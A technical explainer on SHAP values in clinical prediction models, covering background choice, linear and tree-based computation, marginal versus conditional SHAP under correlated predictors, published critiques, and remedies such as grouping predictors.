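If all the background patients had high lactate, the patient's lactate would get a SHAP value of zero, because copying it into their records would change nothing. An intensive care unit that used its own patients as background could therefore give much less credit to signs of severe illness than an emergency department explaining the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example in which the model multiplies two inputs that both equal 1. The inputs share the credit equally if the reference point is (0, 0), but the second input gets all of it if the reference point is (1, 0).

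Copying a patient's values into other patients' records ignores any correlation between those values and the rest of each record. Conditional SHAP instead fills in the missing predictors with values expected given the predictors that are present.

### The linear case

For a linear model, marginal SHAP reduces to a short formula. Logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

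When predictor i is absent, its term averages out to its coefficient times its background mean, bᵢx̄ᵢ. When it is present, the term is bᵢxᵢ. No other term changes when i joins a group, so the difference is the same in every ordering and needs no averaging:

φᵢ = bᵢ × (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

A predictor's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the background mean. Lundberg and Lee derive this by assuming independent predictors, but marginal SHAP does not need that assumption, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated. They also give the base value as the intercept, b₀, but it is the output at the background means, which equals b₀ only if the terms average out to zero in the background data.

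Take the invented emergency department model again, with coefficients of 0.6 per decade over 70, 0.7 for low oxygen and 1.2 for a blood test. Suppose that the background patients have an average age of 78, that 20% have low oxygen and that 75% have a blood test. For a 90-year-old with normal oxygen and a blood test, the SHAP values are:

- age: 0.6 × (2.0 − 0.8) = +0.72
- oxygen: 0.7 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.14
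- blood test: 1.2 × (1 − 0.75) = +0.30

Adding the contributions to the base value of −2.48 gives a total of −1.60, which is a risk of 17%. The blood test has the largest coefficient but contributes less than half as much as age, because most of the background patients also had a test. For a patient without a test, this predictor would contribute −0.90.

SHAP values therefore don't depend on the units of the predictors. If the modeller entered age in years, the coefficient would fall from 0.6 to 0.06, but the SHAP value would still be 0.72. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression in which body mass index has a coefficient of 399. The coefficient is so large because the dataset's compilers had rescaled the predictors to have a standard deviation of about 0.05. A patient whose body mass index is one standard deviation above the mean would have a SHAP value of about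 19 for that predictor, compared with an average outcome of about 154.

The mean absolute SHAP value also depends on how much patients differ on a predictor. If age in the emergency department example has a standard deviation of seven years and roughly follows a bell curve, its mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.34. Low oxygen has a larger coefficient, but its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.22. Statisticians have long made a similar adjustment by multiplying each coefficient by the predictor's standard deviation.

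However, SHAP cannot reveal a curve or an interaction that the model lacks. On the log-odds scale, each predictor's SHAP values in a plain logistic regression lie on a straight line whose slope is the coefficient. Orsini, Moore and Wolk (2022) illustrate this in *Interaction Analysis Based on Shapley Values and Extreme Gradient Boosting*, a study of diet and mortality in 47,770 Swedish adults. They fitted an XGBoost model and, separately for men and women, calculated the difference in average SHAP value between people with and without a healthy diet. Converted to odds ratios, these differences gave a healthy diet an odds ratio for death of 0.74 in men and 0.72 in women.

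Their logistic regression gave odds ratios of 0.75 and 0.70, which differed only because the model included a term that let the effect of diet vary by sex. Without that term, the odds ratio would have been the same for both sexes, whether taken from the regression or from its SHAP values. XGBoost needed no such term, so the ability to find an interaction comes from its trees, not from SHAP. The difference between the sexes could also be due to chance (P = 0.16 in the logistic regression).

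### Why the result differs from a correlation

The linear formula makes it easier to see how SHAP and a correlation matrix can disagree. In a least-squares regression, the coefficients are

b = C⁻¹c

where C is the covariance matrix of the predictors and c lists each predictor's covariance with the outcome. A predictor's correlation with the outcome uses only its own entry in c, along with the two standard deviations. Its coefficient, and therefore its SHAP value, generally depends on all of C and c. If the predictors are uncorrelated, each coefficient is simply the predictor's covariance with the outcome divided by its variance. Ranking predictors by mean absolute SHAP value then gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their correlation, as long as their distributions have similar shapes. Logistic regression has no such closed formula, but its coefficients depend on the other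 predictors in much the same way.

The proxy in the previous section had a correlation of 0.57 with the outcome but a coefficient of zero, so its marginal SHAP value is zero for every patient. In the breakfast example, carbohydrate has no correlation with diabetes but can have a nonzero SHAP value, because the model uses it to adjust the glucose reading. Average glucose in the simulation is 115 and average carbohydrate is 60. For the patient with a glucose of 125 who ate 20 units of carbohydrate, the SHAP values are 0.4 × (125 − 115) = +4.0 for glucose and −0.16 × (20 − 60) = +6.4 for carbohydrate.

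A SHAP plot would therefore show a light breakfast as the main reason for this patient's high predicted risk. This correctly describes how the model calculated the risk, but a reader looking for risk factors could easily conclude that eating less at breakfast raises the risk of diabetes, which is false in the simulation.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Few models are linear, and the full Shapley sum quickly becomes too long to calculate as predictors are added. Twenty predictors form about a million groups, so with 100 background patients the model would have to run about 100 million times to explain one prediction.

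KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model and uses only a sample of the groups. It codes each group as a row of ones and zeros, for present and absent predictors, and calculates v(S) for that group. It then fits a weighted linear regression of v(S) on the ones and zeros. A group with k of the n predictors has the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of groups of that size. With 20 predictors, the weight is 0.05 for a group of one and about one-millionth for a group of ten. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty group and the full group, so the software forces the regression to match them exactly, and the values add up as efficiency requires. If the software used every group, the regression coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values. With a sample of groups they are estimates, and can vary from run to run.

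Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using conditional averages, then simplify the calculation by treating the predictors as independent. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that KernelSHAP therefore computes marginal values, although the stated aim is to compute conditional ones.

KernelSHAP adapts an earlier method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Both explain one prediction at a time with a small linear model. LIME makes altered copies of the patient's record, runs the original model on them, and fits the linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the real record. Users choose what counts as close. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings do not produce Shapley values, so its coefficients need not add up to the prediction.

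TreeSHAP is faster, but works only for models made of decision trees. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) describe in *Explainable AI for Trees* how it uses the structure of each tree to calculate the whole Shapley sum without sampling groups. They estimated that general-purpose methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain one kidney disease model with 333 predictors.

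TreeSHAP has two versions. Interventional TreeSHAP calculates marginal SHAP values from background data. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no separate background data, because the model stores how many training patients went down each branch. When a tree splits on an absent predictor, this version follows both branches and weights them by those counts.

Path-dependent values can change with the order of the splits, even if the predictions stay the same. Suppose that the ten background patients above are the training data and that a tree splits on age before lactate. When age is present and lactate is absent, the algorithm looks only at the five old patients, two of whom have high lactate, and gets an average risk of 32% instead of 29%. A tree that splits on lactate first gives 29% for this group but a different figure when lactate is present and age is absent. For the patient with both factors,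 the SHAP values in percentage points are:

| Calculation | Base value | Age | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference patient with neither factor | 10% | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| Marginal SHAP, ten background patients | 22.5% | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, age split first | 22.5% | 11.0 | 16.5 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, lactate split first | 22.5% | 7.4 | 20.1 |

The effect can be larger than this. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* presents two trees that make identical predictions but rank different predictors first for some of the data. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a pair of trees in which the same predictor's SHAP values have opposite signs. The values that Lundberg and colleagues call exact are computed exactly, but they still depend on the rule for absent predictors.

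Many users never choose between the interventional and path-dependent methods. According to the SHAP software documentation, the current default is interventional if the user supplies background data and path-dependent otherwise. Version 0.47 introduced this setting, called "auto". Two papers that report using TreeSHAP may therefore present different quantities, and readers can tell only if the papers state the version and settings. For the interventional method, the documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 background patients.

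Checking that SHAP values add up to the prediction does not show which background the software used. Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues simulated a linear model with coefficients of 6 and −3. They report SHAP values of 11.07 and 12.55 for one observation, whereas the linear formula with their test-set means gives about 12.0 and 13.1. The reported values fit slightly different means, presumably because the software used another sample as background. Each pair of values, added to its own base value, gives the same prediction of 30.46.

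### Log-odds or probability

By default, the SHAP package explains XGBoost classifiers in log-odds and scikit-learn random forests in probabilities, so two SHAP plots in the same paper can have different scales. In Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues' XGBoost model of breast tumours, the most important predictor had a mean absolute SHAP value of 3.81 in log-odds and 0.26 in probability, or 26 percentage points.

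Like a coefficient, a log-odds SHAP value has no fixed equivalent in percentage points. Age's SHAP value of 0.72 raises the 90-year-old's risk by 7.0 points if we add it first, from 7.7% to 14.7%, and by 7.9 points if we add it last. The 7.7% comes from converting the background patients' average log-odds to a probability, which does not give their average predicted risk.

The scale can also change the ranking of predictors. A predictor that separates patients at 0.1% risk from those at 1% moves the log-odds by 2.3 but the risk by less than one point, whereas one that separates 20% from 50% moves the log-odds by 1.4 but the risk by 30 points. Log-odds are better for checking a logistic regression because the SHAP values then follow its coefficients. Probabilities are usually easier for clinicians to understand, but on that scale the SHAP values show curves and interactions even for a plain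 logistic regression.

### Reading the plots

The SHAP bar chart shows each predictor's mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average of its SHAP values across all patients, ignoring minus signs. Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues fitted an XGBoost model of blood pressure to American survey data and found that age had the largest mean, 5.86 mmHg. Age therefore moved predictions away from the base value by an average of 5.86 mmHg, up for some people and down for others. This figure is not the effect of one more year of age, or the difference between old and young people. The bar also doesn't show direction, so it would look the same if blood pressure fell with age.

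The summary plot described earlier, with one dot per patient in each row, is also called a beeswarm plot because dots that would overlap pile up. It shows the direction of each effect and separates small effects in many patients from large effects in a few, which the bar chart averages together. Lundberg and colleagues modelled 20-year mortality in 14,407 Americans using 79 predictors. In their plot, many medical tests had long tails to the right, meaning that an abnormal result greatly raised the predicted risk of a few people. No similar tails extended to the left, which they explained by saying that there are many more ways to die abnormally early than to live abnormally long.

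A beeswarm plot shows whether higher values of a predictor raise or lower one model's predictions, and the direction may differ in another model fitted to the same patients. In the breast tumour data, a larger perimeter of the cell nuclei lowered the predicted risk of cancer in Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues' neural network, but not in their random forest. The neural network was less accurate, so its plot is a poor guide to how perimeter relates to cancer.

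A dependence plot covers one predictor, with the patient's value on the horizontal axis and the SHAP value on the vertical axis. It can show a curved relationship that is hard to see from the colours of a beeswarm plot. Vertical spread at the same predictor value suggests an interaction. In the mortality model, for example, a systolic blood pressure of 180 mmHg raised the predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones. TreeSHAP can also calculate interaction values, which separate the joint effect of two predictors from the effect of each alone. For the patient in the age and lactate example, compared with the single reference patient, these would be 10 points for age alone, 15 for lactate alone and 15 for the combination.

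The point where a dependence plot crosses zero depends on the background data, so it is not a clinical threshold. Age has mostly positive SHAP values above 50 in the blood pressure model, but this does not mean that the risk begins at 50. In a linear model, the line crosses zero at the background mean, so an older background would move the crossing to the right without any change in the model. A bend in the curve is more informative because it reflects the model's behaviour, but it may be based on very few patients. Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues therefore recommend checking the histogram under the plot.

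Most medical papers do not include a dependence plot. Kim, Lee and Seo (2024), in *CLE-SH*, examined 33 biomedical papers from a single week in April 2024 and found that 28 had a SHAP summary plot but only six had a dependence plot. Papers that showed only some of their predictors usually stopped at a round number, such as 10 or 20, without explaining why. SHAP has no natural cut-off, so the eleventh-ranked predictor may differ very little from the tenth.

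### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, the increase in a model's error after shuffling one predictor's values, also measures how much the model relies on that predictor, but calculating it requires the observed outcomes. It gives each predictor one number for the whole group of patients, so it cannot explain an individual prediction as SHAP does.

Permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP values also scale differently. In a least-squares regression, shuffling a predictor with coefficient b raises the mean squared error by about 2b² times the predictor's variance, whereas its mean absolute SHAP value is proportional to |b|. If two predictors have similarly shaped distributions and one has twice the mean absolute SHAP value of the other, it will have about four times the permutation importance. The two predictors rank in the same order on both measures, but the gap between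 them looks much larger with permutation importance.

In other models the order can change too, particularly if the model has learned chance patterns. SHAP values don't depend on whether predictions are right, so a predictor that the model uses to fit noise can still have large ones. Shuffling that predictor in new patients would leave the error about the same, or even reduce it. The two rankings are worth comparing for models like the hip-fracture model of Li and colleagues, which did much worse in held-back patients.

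## What do SHAP values mean when predictors are correlated?

When predictors are correlated, the way SHAP fills in absent predictors can change the result completely. Marginal SHAP ignores the correlation, whereas conditional SHAP averages the model's output over patients who match this one on the predictors that are present:

- **marginal:** v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest) over the background patients
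- **conditional:** v(S) = average of f(X) over patients with X_S = x_S

Here f is the model, x_S contains the patient's values for the present predictors, and X contains other patients' values. Both versions then use the same Shapley formula, and they agree if the predictors are independent. Some papers call marginal SHAP "off-manifold" and conditional SHAP "observational" or "on-manifold".

### One prediction, divided two ways

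For example, a model might output f = x1 and ignore x2, the other predictor in the dataset. Both predictors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For a patient with a value of 2 on both, the model outputs 2, compared with an average output of 0.

| Predictors present | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
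| x1 only | 2 | 2 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1.6 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

The two columns differ only when x2 is present without x1. Marginal SHAP averages the output over the x1 values of all the background patients, so the average stays at 0. Conditional SHAP averages only over patients with an x2 of 2, whose average x1 is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

A predictor's SHAP value is the average of what it adds to the prediction over the two possible orders. In the marginal version, x1 adds 2 whether it comes first or second, so it gets 2 and x2 gets 0. In the conditional version, x1 adds 2 if it comes first but only 0.4 after x2, for an average of 1.2. x2 adds 1.6 if it comes first and nothing after x1, for an average of 0.8. So x2 gets 40% of the credit even though the model never uses it.

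For any linear model with two standardised predictors, coefficients b₁ and b₂, and a correlation of r, the conditional SHAP value of x1 is

φ₁ = b₁x₁ + ½r(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

The first term is the marginal SHAP value, and the second is the credit that moves between the predictors because of their correlation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) simulates a model with coefficients of 1, 2 and 3 and explains its prediction for a patient with a value of 1 on each predictor. If the predictors are independent, marginal and conditional SHAP both give 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third predictors have a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives them conditional values of 2.4 and 2.6.

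Conditional SHAP thus blends association with added information. A predictor that comes first contributes what it alone indicates about the model's output, which is a form of association. If it comes last, it contributes only the information it adds to the other predictors. In the example, x2 is strongly associated with the output but adds no information, so its conditional SHAP value of 0.8 is the average of 1.6 and 0. Marginal SHAP measures the model's reliance on a predictor, so its value for x2 is zero.

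Marginal and conditional SHAP both assign importance to suppressors, though conditional SHAP assigns less. In the earlier model x1 − x2, where x2 measures only the disturbance in x1, the mean absolute SHAP value of x2 is 71% of x1's with marginal SHAP and 45% with conditional SHAP.

### Patients who could not exist

Marginal SHAP gives x2 the zero that most readers would expect, but it runs the model on some very unlikely patients to get it. About one in six background patients has an x2 below −1, and copying an x1 of 2 into their records pairs a very high value with a low one. Among real patients with an x1 of 2, fewer than one in 100,000 would have an x2 that low. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* describes the procedure as "splicing data points together".

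These strange patients cause no problem when the model is f = x1, because its slope is the same everywhere. The training data determine how boosted trees and neural networks behave for the kinds of patients in those data, but the models' output for other combinations of predictor values can be almost anything.

For example, laboratories usually estimate the kidneys' filtration rate from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A patient with a failing filtration rate on this estimate cannot have normal creatinine, but marginal SHAP creates this combination when it copies a failing rate into a healthy person's record.

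Suppose that half the background patients have both failing filtration and high creatinine, and the other half have neither. Four models make identical predictions for every real patient, a 40% risk of death in the first group and 10% in the second, so each model's average prediction is 25%. The table shows each model's SHAP values, in percentage points, for a patient with both abnormalities.

| How the model behaves | Filtration (marginal) | Creatinine (marginal) | Each predictor (conditional) |
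|---|---|---|---|
| Uses filtration only | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Uses creatinine only | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Predicts 40% only if both are abnormal | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| As above, but predicts 90% for failing filtration with normal creatinine | 27.5 | −12.5 | 7.5 |

In the last row, marginal SHAP makes high creatinine look protective. The negative value comes entirely from the 90% prediction for a patient who could not exist. Conditional SHAP never uses that prediction, but it gives the same values for all four models, so it cannot show which test a model uses. This could matter if someone mistyped a patient's creatinine, because the second model's prediction would change while the first model's would stay the same.

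A dishonest developer could exploit these gaps in the data. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe earlier work that made a biased model look unbiased in its marginal explanations by altering it only for unrealistic inputs, so it still treated real cases as before. They argue that conditional SHAP can also be manipulated in regions with very little data. Their alternative takes both the model's output and the density of the data into account, but it does not satisfy some of the axioms that Sundararajan and Najmi proposed.

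Apart from the problem of unrealistic patients, SHAP rankings can differ when predictors are correlated because models rely on those predictors to different degrees. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) fitted four models to 1,500 UK Biobank participants to identify those who had had a heart attack. The models had similar accuracy, but body mass index ranked third in the boosted-tree model, seventh in a support vector machine, and last of ten predictors in the decision tree and the logistic regression. The researchers warn that SHAP assumes independent predictors, and that most of theirs were correlated. But the models may have relied on body mass index to different degrees, and marginal SHAP should then rank it differently. Marginal SHAP needs the independence assumption only if readers want to treat its values as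 conditional ones.

### Credit for predictors that the model ignores

Sundararajan and Najmi found that conditional SHAP also gives credit to unused predictors in patient data. Their linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to data on 442 patients, used only three of the ten predictors (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement). Conditional SHAP still gave non-zero values to the other seven, including age and sex. Some of this credit probably came from conditioning on too few matching patients, a separate problem from correlation.

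They also constructed a small dataset in which correlation alone gives a nonzero SHAP value to a variable the model does not use. The model is f = y², and almost every record has x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, equally often. The only other type of record, which is very rare, has x = 5 and y = 5. The average output is close to 2.5, and the output for the rare record is 25. Only the rare record has x = 5 or y = 5, so knowing either value is enough to determine the output. Conditional SHAP therefore splits the difference of 22.5 equally between x and y, giving 11.25 to each.

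This breaks the dummy axiom as Sundararajan and Najmi apply it, to the model itself. It doesn't break Shapley's original version, which applies to v(S), because in conditional SHAP knowing x changes v(S). The disagreement is over whether the axiom should apply to the model or to the averages SHAP calculates from it.

Conditional SHAP can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In another of their examples, f = 100x + y, and the records (x, y) = (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising y always raises the output. Yet for a patient with x = 1, the conditional SHAP value of y is about +16 when y is 0 and −8 when y is 1. The value is positive when y is 0 because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, which makes the output high. A reader of a beeswarm plot would conclude that the model treats high y as protective.

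The values also depend on which unused variables the researcher includes in the explanation. If x2 is left out of the first example, x1 gets the full 2. If the researcher includes x2 and an exact copy of it, x1's share falls to 0.93 and the two unused predictors together get 1.07, even though the model has not changed. A team that includes six versions of the same blood pressure reading could make a predictor that the model uses rank much lower.

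Chen and colleagues saw this effect in American health survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but did not use body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index a value of zero. When they included it in a conditional explanation, it received credit and the other predictors' shares fell.

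Conditional SHAP can credit a variable that the model doesn't use if it is correlated with one the model does use. Whether this credit is misleading or useful depends on the reader's purpose. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that a hospital could remove a sensitive variable from a model, see SHAP credit it anyway, and wrongly conclude that the model still used it. Chen and colleagues regard the same credit as a possible warning of bias, because a model without ethnicity may still make predictions that differ by ethnicity if it uses postcode or insurance status. Conditional SHAP could reveal that pattern, although they note that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

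### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. They call marginal SHAP "true to the model" because it credits only predictors that the model uses, and conditional SHAP "true to the data" because it accounts for the correlations between predictors in the patient data. They tested each version on a task they expected to suit it.

The first task used a logistic regression that predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the predictors by SHAP value, then set as many as ten of them to their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they used the marginal SHAP ranking. This result was almost mathematically certain, because setting a predictor to its average in a logistic regression removes exactly its marginal SHAP value from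 the log-odds, so no other ranking could reduce them faster. The experiment usefully demonstrates what marginal SHAP measures, but it isn't independent evidence in its favour. It also measured only the predicted risk of default, which could fall without any change in whether the applicant repays.

For the second task, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response by adding up 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a LASSO model and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP value, using both conditional and marginal SHAP. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. LASSO tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so it sometimes drops the gene that affects the response. Conditional SHAP gives some credit to the dropped genes, but it also credits correlated genes that don't affect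 the response.

Elastic net, a relative of LASSO, tends to spread its coefficients across correlated predictors. Marginal SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes from an elastic net than from LASSO, and Chen and colleagues describe this approach as about as effective as LASSO with conditional SHAP. Estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, whereas tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. For researchers who want a list of candidate genes, the choice of model may therefore matter as much as the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP.

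In clinical prediction, marginal SHAP suits a doctor who wants to know why the model gave this patient a high risk, or an engineer who wants to know which data errors would change the prediction. Conditional SHAP suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about the predicted risk, including ones the model could have used instead. Neither version shows what would happen if someone changed the patient's blood pressure. Variants that add causal assumptions try to show this, and *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that they match marginal SHAP in a linear model whose two predictors are correlated only through a common cause.

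Researchers have not agreed on which version to use, or even on who supports which. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy". It also cites Sundararajan and Najmi in support of the conditional version, although they criticised it. A paper may therefore calculate a different version of SHAP values from the one its cited source supports, so readers should check how the software filled in absent predictors.

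### An objection that does not involve correlation

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a broader criticism of SHAP in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They define a predictor as relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of predictor values that guarantees the prediction. They found models in which SHAP gives credit to irrelevant predictors and zero to relevant ones.

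One of their examples translates easily into medicine. Suppose a model reads test A in patients with diabetes and test B in everyone else, and predicts disease if the test it reads is positive. A patient has diabetes, a negative test A and a positive test B, so the model predicts no disease. Diabetes and the negative test A guarantee this prediction, which makes test B irrelevant. If all combinations of the three predictors are equally common, the average output is 0.5 and the SHAP values are:

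- diabetes: −0.25
- test A: −0.375
- test B: +0.125

The positive test B appears to raise this patient's risk, although the model does not use test B in patients with diabetes. Test B gets a positive SHAP value because SHAP sometimes treats the patient's diabetes status as unknown and fills it in from substitute patients. Half of these substitutes have no diabetes, so test B determines their predictions. The three predictors are independent, so correlation does not cause this result, and marginal and conditional SHAP give the same values.

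*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant predictor can outrank a relevant one in models with four or more yes-or-no predictors. A defender of SHAP could reply that relevance concerns what guarantees this patient's result, while SHAP compares the patient with a background population. If that population contains only patients with diabetes, test B gets a SHAP value of zero. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that SHAP values also fail to match the information from adversarial examples, small changes to the input that alter the prediction. This objection is fair if a doctor uses SHAP to find out what would reverse a decision.

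The critics' later work attributes these problems to v(S), not to the Shapley formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) sets out properties that v(S) must have to avoid them. For example, if v(S) equals 1 when the known values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, diabetes and test A get half each, and test B gets nothing. *The Explanation Game* (2025) recommends abandoning existing SHAP implementations where rigour is essential, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still cites Shapley values as a prime example of a method that lacks rigour.

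Their definition of relevance fits a model that outputs a class better than one that outputs a probability. In a logistic regression, guaranteeing a risk of exactly 17.3% normally requires fixing every predictor with a non-zero coefficient, so all of those predictors would count as relevant. For models that output probabilities, as most clinical models do, the practical lesson is only that a SHAP value can reflect what the model does with other kinds of patients. The background data should therefore resemble the patients a doctor wants to compare the current patient with.

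### Is SHAP immune to multicollinearity?

Some medical papers say that SHAP solves the problem of correlated predictors. In *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States*, Treister-Goltzman (2025) used 33 predictors to model the percentage of babies with low birth weight. Each of the 455 observations was one of 35 cities in one of 13 years, not a patient. She expected many predictors to be highly correlated, such as poverty and crime, or obesity and diabetes. She still described the ranking of predictors as "invulnerable to possible multicollinearity", because SHAP averages over every order in which predictors can join the model.

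SHAP averages a predictor's contribution over the orders in which predictors can be added. This stops the result from depending on which predictor comes first, but it does not separate correlated predictors. In a linear model, a predictor's marginal SHAP value is proportional to its coefficient, so if correlation makes the coefficient unstable, the SHAP value is just as unstable.

Treister-Goltzman's results show how SHAP values can depend on which correlated predictors a model keeps. She explained four models, each of which accounted for about 80% of the variation in the test data. Poverty was among the influential predictors in three of them. The fourth, best subset selection, kept only single-parent families, chlamydia infections, violent crime and hazardous air, so poverty's marginal SHAP value there would be exactly zero. A health department that read only the best-subset plot would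 see violent crime but not poverty. She sensibly guarded against this by comparing several models and emphasising predictors that recurred.

Conditional SHAP fits the claim better in one respect, because it gives two predictors that are exact copies equal credit however the model divides its reliance between them. But it still depends heavily on correlation, which determines how much credit each predictor gets. The paper lists the software packages used but not the rule for handling absent predictors, so readers cannot tell which version of SHAP the plots show.

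She was right that correlated predictors don't necessarily make predictions worse, as the radiotherapy simulations also showed. But a model can predict well even when its SHAP ranking is little help in deciding which of several correlated predictors deserves attention.

### Treatment-resistant hypertension

A study of high blood pressure shows how much the choice of SHAP variant can matter in patient records. *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models* (La Cava, Lee and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,200 primary-care patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. One aim was to identify patients with apparent treatment-resistant hypertension, roughly meaning blood pressure that stays high on three types of drug or takes four to control. A LASSO-type logistic regression kept 130 of the 331 candidate predictors.

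In the regression's first SHAP plot, many of the top predictors, such as the patient's lowest HDL cholesterol, had no obvious connection with resistant hypertension. The researchers suspected that correlation among the predictors was the cause, so they recalculated the SHAP values with an adjustment for covariance, which gives conditional SHAP values. The top predictors then included the number of visits while on four or more blood pressure drugs, systolic blood pressure, and days on medication.

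The second list does not necessarily explain the model better, even though it looks much more sensible. The researchers say that the unadjusted values are faithful to the model, while the adjusted values are more faithful to the correlations in the data. The model used lowest HDL cholesterol, so its predictions could change if a laboratory changed its HDL test, and only the first plot would show this risk. The second list was also likely to look sensible because doctors had classified the patients by counting their drugs and checking their blood pressure, so the drug and blood pressure variables were close to the definition of the outcome.

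The team's preferred solution was a smaller model. Their own method, FEAT, searches for short combinations of simple rules and produced a model with six predictors. Its area under the ROC curve in the test patients was 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the 130-predictor regression. Adjusting its SHAP values for covariance spread importance slightly more evenly across the predictors but did not change the overall interpretation. Having so few predictors also let the researchers investigate an odd one, a maximum blood calcium above 10.1 mg/dL. High calcium was more common in patients who had spent more days on thiazide diuretics, a type of blood pressure drug, so it was probably partly a proxy for treatment.

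The simpler model did not perform quite as well as a random forest, which had an area under the curve of 0.96. Even so, a team whose marginal and conditional plots disagree sharply should consider whether the model needs so many overlapping predictors.

### Grouping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to report correlated predictors as a group. In the f = x1 example, the marginal values of 2 and 0 and the conditional values of 1.2 and 0.8 both add up to 2. In the kidney example, filtration and creatinine together get 15 percentage points in every row of the table. In both examples, the versions of SHAP give the group the same total but divide it differently. The total can also differ between versions if the group is correlated with predictors outside it.

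Grouping works best when the members measure the same thing, such as prothrombin time and INR in the sepsis study by Diwan and colleagues. A chart could show these two as a single "clotting" bar. Researchers should add up each patient's SHAP values before taking absolute values. In the last row of the kidney table, adding first gives 15 points, but taking absolute values first gives 40. However, a group's total doesn't show which member the model relies on. Researchers should choose the groups before they see the SHAP plot, because otherwise they could make a favoured theme rank higher by giving it more members.

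The SHAP package's Partition explainer can group predictors automatically using hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar predictors first and then merges the resulting clusters step by step. The correlation matrix can serve as the measure of similarity. The explainer divides credit among the large clusters, then among the smaller clusters inside them, and finally among individual predictors.

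In *Explainability of random survival forests in predicting conversion risk*, Sarica, Aracri and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 387 patients with mild cognitive impairment, 171 of whom developed Alzheimer's disease within four years. They clustered the predictors by the size of their correlations and compared the SHAP values with and without correlated predictors. The top predictors barely changed, and the researchers concluded that their model was stable despite multicollinearity.

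That conclusion goes further than the comparison supports. Clustering changes which groups of predictors the software tests together, but the software can still fill in absent predictors from background data while ignoring the ones present. With f = x1, it would then give 2 to x1 and 0 to x2, as before. Two of the three top predictors, FDG and HCI, also came from the same kind of brain scan, so they may be better understood as one source of information. About half the values for each of the top three were missing. The researchers filled these gaps separately for patients who did and did not develop Alzheimer's, which could have introduced information about the outcome into the filled-in values and inflated the importance of all three predictors.

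Another option is to calculate conditional SHAP properly, which requires a good model of how the predictors vary together. The easiest approach is to assume a multivariate normal distribution, because the expected value of each absent predictor then has a simple formula. This assumption may be reasonable for laboratory values after transformation, but it fits yes-or-no predictors badly. More flexible methods train a second model to estimate the averages. Yeh and colleagues point out that this model can be harder to train than the original, and that sampling from the conditional distribution can take 10 to 100 times as much computation as other approaches.

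Path-dependent TreeSHAP only partly approximates conditional SHAP. Its branch counts reflect some of the correlation among predictors, but it always gives zero to a predictor that no tree uses, whereas conditional SHAP would give that predictor credit if it were correlated with predictors the trees do use.

*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) tests a conditional method, based on the bell-curve assumption, on boosted-tree models of diabetes in 768 patients and heart disease in 303, as well as on two simulated datasets. The paper criticises KernelSHAP for assuming independent predictors, then reports as a success that its own values "closely align with Kernel SHAP". But the two methods should often disagree when predictors are correlated, for example when one gives two predictors values of 1.2 and 0.8 and the other gives them 2 and 0. Some neighbouring predictors in the simulated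 data had correlations above 0.99. Close agreement there could mean that the model already spread its reliance evenly, or that the new method did not capture the correlations. By default, the new method also replaces absent predictors with their expected values and runs the model once. For a tree model, the result can differ from the average output over patients.

Salih and colleagues suggest re-ranking predictors by repeatedly removing the top one and retraining the model. The new ranking accounts for correlation, but it describes a series of models rather than the one doctors would use.

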